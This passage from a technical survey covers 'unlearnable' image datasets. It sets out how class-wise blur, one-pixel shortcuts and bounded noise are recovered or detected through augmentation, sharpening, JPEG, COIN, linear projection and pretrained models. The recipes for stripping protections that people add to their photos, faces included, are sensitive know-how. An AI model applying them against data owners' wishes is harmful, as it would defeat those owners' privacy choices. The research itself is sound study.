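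The random noise from Tao and colleagues is class-wise and needs no source model, like the blur and the one-pixel shortcut. It lowered accuracy to 10.12% in ordinary training, but adversarial training recovered the accuracy almost completely, so those two properties alone can't explain resistance to adversarial training. Overwriting or filtering the image isn't necessary for resistance either, because the colour shift is only added to it. The most plausible remaining explanation is the size of the perturbation relative to the training radius.

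Perturbation size is probably not the whole explanation, because Peng and Chen's class-wise scaling and shifting resisted adversarial training much better than error-minimising noise with the same budget. The methods in the table also spread the change over the picture differently, from a single dot to an even tint, and the colour shift may have been tested with different training settings from the others.

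An experiment could isolate the effect of size by varying only the strength of a single method, and the colour shift would suit this well. Researchers could fix one direction in colour space for each of the ten classes and multiply all ten by the same factor, giving shifts of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They would train on each version at radii of 4/255 and 8/255, keeping the images, network and training procedure otherwise the same. If the effect depends on size relative to the radius, accuracy should fall once the shift is clearly larger than the radius, and the point where it falls should move when the radius doubles.

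## How protected data is recovered or detected

Adversarial training is slow and largely fails against the one-pixel shortcut and class-wise blur. Trainers can also use methods that need less computation, such as distorting, sharpening or compressing the images before or during training. Most of these work well on some perturbations and badly on others, so it helps the trainer to know which kind the owner used.

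### Covering or moving the pixel

Training usually includes data augmentation, which varies each image at random every time it is used. Wu and colleagues tested three kinds beyond the usual small crops and flips. Cutout covers a randomly placed square, RandAugment applies random distortions such as rotations and colour changes, and Mixup blends two images and their labels. The figures are clean test accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

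| Augmentation | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | One-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% |
| Mixup | 94.75% | 38.18% | 33.13% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 25.83% | 61.68% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 51.66% | 71.18% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 36.26% | 79.70% |

On CIFAR-10 the Cutout square is usually 16 pixels wide, so it hides any given pixel away from the border about a quarter of the time. When it hides the pixel that carries the shortcut, the network can lower its loss only by learning what the picture shows. If the noise covers the whole image, Cutout removes only the part under the square, and the rest is still enough to identify the class, as a patch of noise was in Huang and colleagues' tests.

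RandAugment can move the pixel as well as change its colour. The movement probably matters more, since the pixel colour used for a class gives little protection once the pixel's position varies.

The owner can respond by changing more pixels, since Cutout's square is less likely to cover all of several scattered pixels. Accuracy under Cutout fell from 61.68% with one changed pixel to 39.99% with two, 25.42% with three and 20.15% with four. Under RandAugment, the corresponding figures were 71.18%, 46.45%, 34.66% and 33.51%.

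### Sharpening the blurred images

Cutout does little against class-wise blur because covering part of a blurred image leaves the rest blurred. Sadasivan and colleagues measured 25.80% accuracy with Cutout and 25.53% with Mixup. Their search for filters that would reverse the blur reached at most 46.21%. Blurring the training images again with random 3 × 3 filters lowered accuracy from 18.48% to 9.2% or 13.37%, depending on the strength. The best result among their regularisation and augmentation tests was 50.72%, from a penalty that keeps the network's weights close to orthogonal.

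Kim and Sandoval-Segura had much more success in 2024 by sharpening the images and then removing their finest detail. Their basic sharpening filter is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.375&0\\-0.375&2.5&-0.375\\0&-0.375&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter's entries add up to 1, so a flat area keeps its brightness, while a pixel that is brighter than its neighbours becomes even brighter. In the random version, the trainer draws the centre entry from a normal distribution around 2.5. It then draws the four neighbouring entries around the value that would make the total 1, so images of the same class get slightly different filters.

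Kim and Sandoval-Segura remove fine detail from each image with the discrete cosine transform, which splits the image into waves of different frequencies. On CIFAR-10 they keep the lowest 30% of frequencies in each direction, which is roughly a 10 × 10 corner of the 32 × 32 grid of coefficients, or about a tenth of the numbers that describe the image.

| Treatment of the blurred images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
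|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
| Fixed sharpening | 26.48% | 23.82% | 5.04% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 27.27% | 6.34% |
| Removing fast waves | 37.48% | 21.06% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening, then removing fast waves | 72.60% | 50.87% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening, then removing fast waves | 78.53% | 53.33% | 43.08% |
| Clean images, for comparison | 94.34% | 74.41% | 81.76% |

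The one-dimensional filter $(a,1,a)$, which multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $1+2a\cos\omega$, helps explain why removing fast waves matters. If one class has $a=0.1$ and another has $a=0.3$, the fastest waves keep 67% of their strength relative to the slowest in the first class but only 25% in the second, which makes the classes easy to tell apart. At the 30% cut-off, the figures are 93% and 85%, so most of the difference between the filters is in the waves that the trainer removes.

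Removing the waves also leaves the training images much smoother than the clean test images. The fixed sharpening filter makes the finest surviving waves up to about 1.6 times as strong, which may be why combining the two steps works so much better than either alone. Randomising the filters, which Kim and Sandoval-Segura emphasise, raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only six points over fixed sharpening. On the ImageNet subset, sharpening makes little difference, and the final accuracy is only about half of that from training on clean images.

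### Multiplying by a random matrix

Li, Wang and colleagues start from the Gaussian model of the blur, in which the owner multiplies each example of class $y$ by the same matrix $A_y$. The trainer doesn't know $A_y$ and so cannot invert it, but can multiply each example by a further random matrix $A_r$. The product $A_rA_y$ then varies from one example to the next, so the network can no longer use it to identify the class.

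Their method, COIN, builds $A_r$ from small random shifts. For a list of values $x$, it works like this:

1. For each position $i$, draw a shift $s_i$ at random between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.
2. Round $s_i$ down to a whole number $m_i$, and call the remainder $n_i$.
3. Replace the value at position $i$ with $(1-n_i)\,x_{i+m_i}+n_i\,x_{i+m_i+1}$.

A shift of 1.3 gives 70% of the value one place to the right plus 30% of the one two places to the right. A shift of −0.4 gives 60% of the original value plus 40% of the one to its left. For an image, COIN draws a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to two pixels for each pixel, then mixes the four pixels nearest to the shifted point. Larger shifts hide the blur better but also distort the picture more, so accuracy rises and then falls as the maximum shift $\alpha$ grows.

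On blurred CIFAR-10 images, COIN raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 26.49% to 71.90%, compared with 50.59% for adversarial training and 45.10% for JPEG compression. COIN also worked on filters that blur only horizontally or only vertically, reaching about 75% on each. On the ImageNet subset it reached 37.80%, no better than adversarial training at 37.82%, perhaps because COIN's two-pixel shift is too small to disguise the nine-pixel filter used there.

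COIN also works against the one-pixel shortcut, raising accuracy from 28.4% to 80.1%. This is expected, because its random shifts move the coloured pixel, blend it with its neighbours or drop it. COIN raised accuracy on bounded, class-wise random noise from 16.8% to 81.1%. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not work on every kind of unlearnable data.

### Compressing bounded noise

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and much bounded noise consists of such detail. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and calculates the strengths of 64 waves in each block. It then rounds each strength to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for higher-frequency waves and for lower quality settings.

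On the scale from 0 to 255, random noise that changes every pixel value by 8 has a typical strength of 8 in each wave. At quality 50, the usual step for the fastest brightness wave is 99, so JPEG rounds any strength below about 50 to zero. The noise in that wave disappears unless the picture is strong there. At quality 90, the step is 20, and some of the noise remains.

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published accuracies for eight bounded methods at different quality settings. They include neural tangent noise, which uses a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, and self-ensemble noise, which uses several saved stages of one network's training.

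| Perturbation on CIFAR-10 | Quality 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 90.99% | 89.74% | 87.87% | 87.67% | 87.06% | 83.90% |
| Error-minimising | 25.75% | 44.15% | 55.12% | 70.94% | 72.50% | 80.94% |
| Robust error-minimising | 67.21% | 81.64% | 82.85% | 83.56% | 84.58% | 82.79% |
| Fowl and colleagues' method | 20.10% | 64.80% | 78.69% | 84.01% | 84.12% | 83.14% |
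| Neural tangent | 41.57% | 53.70% | 63.48% | 67.31% | 72.97% | 74.64% |
| Self-ensemble | 12.18% | 64.09% | 83.08% | 87.08% | 86.21% | 82.43% |
| Autoregressive | 53.53% | 79.61% | 86.53% | 87.64% | 86.74% | 83.35% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 26.17% | 29.94% | 34.72% | 40.20% | 54.04% | 79.34% |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 35.26% | 41.55% | 50.87% | 58.37% | 67.89% | 76.71% |

At JPEG quality 10, accuracy is at least 74% for every protection method, compared with 83.90% on clean images. For several methods, milder compression restores more accuracy. Robust error-minimising noise loses most of its effect even at quality 90.

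Yu and colleagues' linearly separable patterns survive JPEG compression best. They make these patterns by enlarging small ones into broad patches, and JPEG preserves low frequencies best. But the patterns depend on colour. When Liu and colleagues converted the training images to greyscale, the accuracy of models trained on them rose to 82.79%. For error-minimising noise, it rose to 89.15%, about the same as for clean greyscale images. Greyscale barely helps with class-wise blur (23.74%), which applies the same filter to red, green and blue.

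### Noise across the whole spectrum

Cai and colleagues designed their June 2026 method, FUSE, to survive the removal of fast waves. They train a network to generate the noise. At each training step, they delete a random band of waves from the protected image and require the remaining noise to keep the classification loss low. They also reward noise whose energy is spread evenly, which they measure with the entropy

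$$H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v)$$

Here $P(u,v)$ is the share of the noise's energy at horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$. Entropy is highest when all frequencies have equal shares. Another part of the loss pushes the source model to make the same prediction from the low-frequency half of the protected image as from the high-frequency half, so that the low frequencies also mislead a model.

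Cai and colleagues compared FUSE, with noise kept within 8/255, with other bounded methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. They write that model-free methods, in which they include class-wise blur, lose much of their effect when the trainer filters out high frequencies. Kim and Sandoval-Segura's results support this only in part. Filtering alone raised accuracy on blurred data from 2.68% to 40.84% on the ImageNet subset, but only from 23.25% to 37.48% on CIFAR-10.

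### Learning which augmentation to use

Different perturbations require different augmentations, so a trainer could search for a suitable one automatically. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, October 2026) does this in three steps.

1. Train a network $f$ on the protected images until its loss is close to zero, so that it relies on the shortcut.
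2. Keep $f$ fixed and learn a combination of augmentations $T_\theta$ that raises its loss.
3. Train a new network. In the early passes, make several augmented copies of each image and use only the copy with the highest loss.

The second step maximises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(T_\theta(x)),y\big)-\lambda_1\|\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2-\lambda_2\|T_\theta(x)-x\|_2^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the features that a pretrained network extracts. The two penalties are necessary because turning the whole picture black would also raise the loss. The search covers up to 18 operations, including rotations, colour changes, greyscale and blur.

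With a ResNet-18 and error-minimising noise, the learned augmentations gave 80.0% accuracy, and augmentations chosen at random from the same operations gave 77.29%. The gain was larger with neural tangent noise and the small network MobileNetV2 (83.28% against 66.45%). When high-loss copies were not selected, accuracy stayed near 25%. The learned augmentations also transfer poorly, as random choices did better on autoregressive noise, which was not used in the search.

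Dang and colleagues tested six bounded methods on CIFAR-10 but neither of the unbounded ones. The approach may not carry over to class-wise blur, since extra random blur made that protection stronger in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests.

### Projecting out a class-wise pattern

If every image of a class carries the same added pattern, a very simple model can find it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use this to clean the images before training:

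1. Train a linear classifier on the released CIFAR-10 images for 20 passes. Its weights form ten lists of 3,072 numbers, one list per class.
2. Find ten perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space, and make them the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. Replace each image $x$ with $x-QQ^\top x$, which removes everything that lies along those directions.

The method generally removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions. If the classifier put all its weight on one colour value of one pixel, for example, the method would set that value to zero in every image. It loses a modest amount of real information, and accuracy on clean data falls from 94.37% to 90.16%. Training the linear classifier for longer often makes the result worse, possibly because the classifier starts to fit the pictures as well as the pattern.

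| Perturbation | Same for the whole class? | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Yes | 10.03% | 90.37% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | Yes | 14.49% | 89.98% |
| One-pixel shortcut | Yes | 15.35% | 87.94% |
| Regions-4 | Yes | 10.32% | 86.87% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | No | 24.56% | 65.17% |
| Robust error-minimising | No | 26.86% | 25.83% |
| Fowl and colleagues' method | No | 7.96% | 14.74% |
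| Autoregressive | No | 13.77% | 13.03% |

Projection works equally well on the one-pixel shortcut and bounded class-wise noise, regardless of the perturbation's size. It does little against autoregressive noise, because a linear model fits that noise badly.

Projection also works poorly against class-wise blur, even though the blur uses one filter per class. Li, Wang and colleagues reached only 29.77% accuracy with it. The blur's effect on each pixel depends on the image, so it adds no fixed pattern. In the Gaussian model, most of the evidence for the filter is in the quadratic term, which a linear classifier cannot use.

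### Combining a pixel with bounded noise

Wu and colleagues made CIFAR-10-S by combining error-minimising noise with the one-pixel shortcut, so the trainer has two shortcuts to remove. Adversarial training removes the noise but not the pixel, so accuracy is 10.61%. Cutout covers the pixel but leaves most of the noise, and accuracy is 24.38%. Accuracy reaches 39.62% with RandAugment and, in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests, 39.43% with orthogonal projection.

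Combining adversarial training with RandAugment gives only 46.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10-S, though this is the highest of Wu and colleagues' nine training settings. The two methods interfere with each other, as they did on data with the one-pixel change alone. The highest accuracy in any setting was 79.70% for the one-pixel change alone and 86.71% for the noise alone.

A trainer could probably do better by removing the shortcuts one at a time. Wu and colleagues add the pixel after the noise, so it has exactly the same colour in all 5,000 images of a class, which almost never happens in natural photographs. The trainer could look for positions where the colour doesn't vary within a class and replace those pixels in every image with the average of their neighbours. That would leave only the bounded noise, which adversarial training can undo.

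### Finding altered images

A program can find a perturbation that people cannot see if the perturbation repeats across a class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that averaging the images of a class can expose a class-wise pattern. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Averaging 5,000 images shrinks this random variation to $0.25/\sqrt{5000}\approx 0.0035$, or 0.9/255. A shared pattern of 8/255 is about nine times as large and stands out from the smooth average picture. Sample-wise noise has no shared pattern, so averaging mostly cancels it out.

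The one-pixel shortcut is about the easiest perturbation to detect, because of both its constant colour and its brightness. Blur is harder to detect. Sadasivan and colleagues note that ordinary datasets contain blurred photographs, so a trainer can't always tell whether a particular blurred image is protected. They concede that someone might notice if the whole dataset is blurred.

Li, Wang and colleagues detect blurred images by their dark edges. They add up the red, green and blue values separately along each of the four edges, which gives 12 numbers per image, and train a linear classifier on them. Compared with 50% for guessing, the classifier's accuracy was between 87.63% and 90.94% on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.89% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet.

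These figures overstate how useful the detector would be on an unknown dataset. Half of the test images were blurred and the other half had other perturbations, including the one-pixel shortcut. None were clean, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag an ordinary photograph with a dark border. A data owner could also avoid the dark edges by repeating the outermost pixels before filtering, instead of treating everything outside the image as black.

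Li, Wang and colleagues cite a detector for bounded noise by Zhu, Yu and Gao (2024) and say it does not cover blurs. The two detectors were built to answer different questions, so comparing them doesn't show which family of perturbations is easier to detect.

A trainer can notice warning signs during training, whichever family of perturbation was used. Networks trained on one-pixel data reached very high training accuracy within a few passes, much sooner than on clean data. Dang and colleagues write that several earlier recovery methods rely on unusually low training loss as the sign. A trainer who also has some clean, labelled images can compare accuracy on the two sets. A model that scores nearly 100% on the training data and 15% on the clean images has almost certainly learned a shortcut, though the gap doesn't reveal which one.

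### Partly protected datasets

If the owner controls only part of the training set, the trainer may not need any of these methods. Sadasivan and colleagues blurred different fractions of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 normally, with and without the blurred images.

| Share of images blurred | Clean images only | Clean and blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 93.28% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 91.34% |
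| 60% | 89.77% | 89.91% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 85.61% |

Adding the blurred images changes accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so they barely help or harm the trainer. Accuracy falls to 18.48% only when every image is blurred.

Bounded noise has the same limit, and images protected with some kinds of it still improve a model's accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a network trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 68.78% accuracy. Adding the other nine tenths in protected form raised accuracy to 70.37% with error-minimising noise, 74.81% with perturbation-induced linearization, 80.40% with Fowl and colleagues' method and 82.47% with self-ensemble noise. If protected data should contribute nothing to training, the last two methods do badly.

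Owners who control a whole class are in a better position. When Liu and colleagues protected a single class, the model lost accuracy mainly on that class. In face recognition each person is a class, so someone who protects every published photograph of themselves might benefit even if nobody else protects theirs. One old, unprotected photograph could weaken that protection.

Liu and colleagues explain the results for partly protected data with gradients. Let $\alpha$ now be the protected share of the data, $L_u$ the average loss on protected images and $L_c$ the average loss on clean ones. The trainer minimises $\alpha L_u+(1-\alpha)L_c$. After one small step of size $\eta$, the loss on the clean images changes by approximately

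$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big]$$

If the two gradients are orthogonal, then $\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u=0$ and only $-\eta(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2$ remains. The network learns from the clean images as it would without the protected ones, but with smaller steps.

The measurements contradict the assumption of orthogonal gradients early in training but support it later. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0 for orthogonal gradients and 1 for gradients in the same direction. After the first pass, it was 1.000 for autoregressive noise and for Fowl and colleagues' method, and 0.561 for Liu and colleagues' own method. By the tenth pass, it was between −0.093 and 0.006 for all eight methods. The researchers took these measurements while training on fully protected data, not on a mixture.

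When protected and clean images are mixed, the protected ones may have little influence simply because networks fit them very quickly. Once the loss on those images is close to zero, their gradient is usually small too, so later training updates come mostly from the clean images.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained network can already recognise objects before fine-tuning on protected data, so it can rely less on a shortcut. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this in *When Priors Backfire* (March 2026) with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares it with a randomly initialised ResNet-18. All the perturbations are bounded.

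| Perturbation on CIFAR-10 | Random start | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-based noise (GUE) | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |
| None (clean images) | not reported | 84.10% |

In a test of whether earlier learning was responsible, replacing the pretrained layers one after another with random ones steadily lowered accuracy on the protected data. Using a pretrained source model to make the noise helped the data owner only in some cases. It lowered accuracy to 56.08% for robust error-minimising noise but only to 59.84% for ordinary error-minimising noise.

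BAIT is Li, Xu and colleagues' own method. A pretrained network can often predict the correct label from the picture alone, so BAIT sets the pattern against the picture. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train a pretrained source model on images that carry their own class's pattern, with the correct labels.
2. Add the pattern of another class to each image, such as the dog pattern to a cat, and adjust the pattern so that the model predicts "dog".

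In BAIT, the wrong class is first the one the model most easily confuses with the right one, then a random one, and finally the least similar one. Accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three. BAIT also holds up well under JPEG compression at quality 30, where accuracy is 20.41%, but accuracy rises to 68.08% at quality 10. Because BAIT's patterns are class-wise, averaging and orthogonal projection are obvious methods for a trainer to try next.

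There is less evidence on unbounded perturbations. Sadasivan and colleagues reached 42.42% accuracy by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on blurred CIFAR-10 images, and 48.22% by training only a new final layer. Both figures are well above the 18.48% from a random start but below most of the results for bounded noise, although the training settings differed. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it on the one-pixel version. They report that it still did badly on clean images afterwards. A network that has already learned to recognise the objects can therefore still switch to an easier rule.
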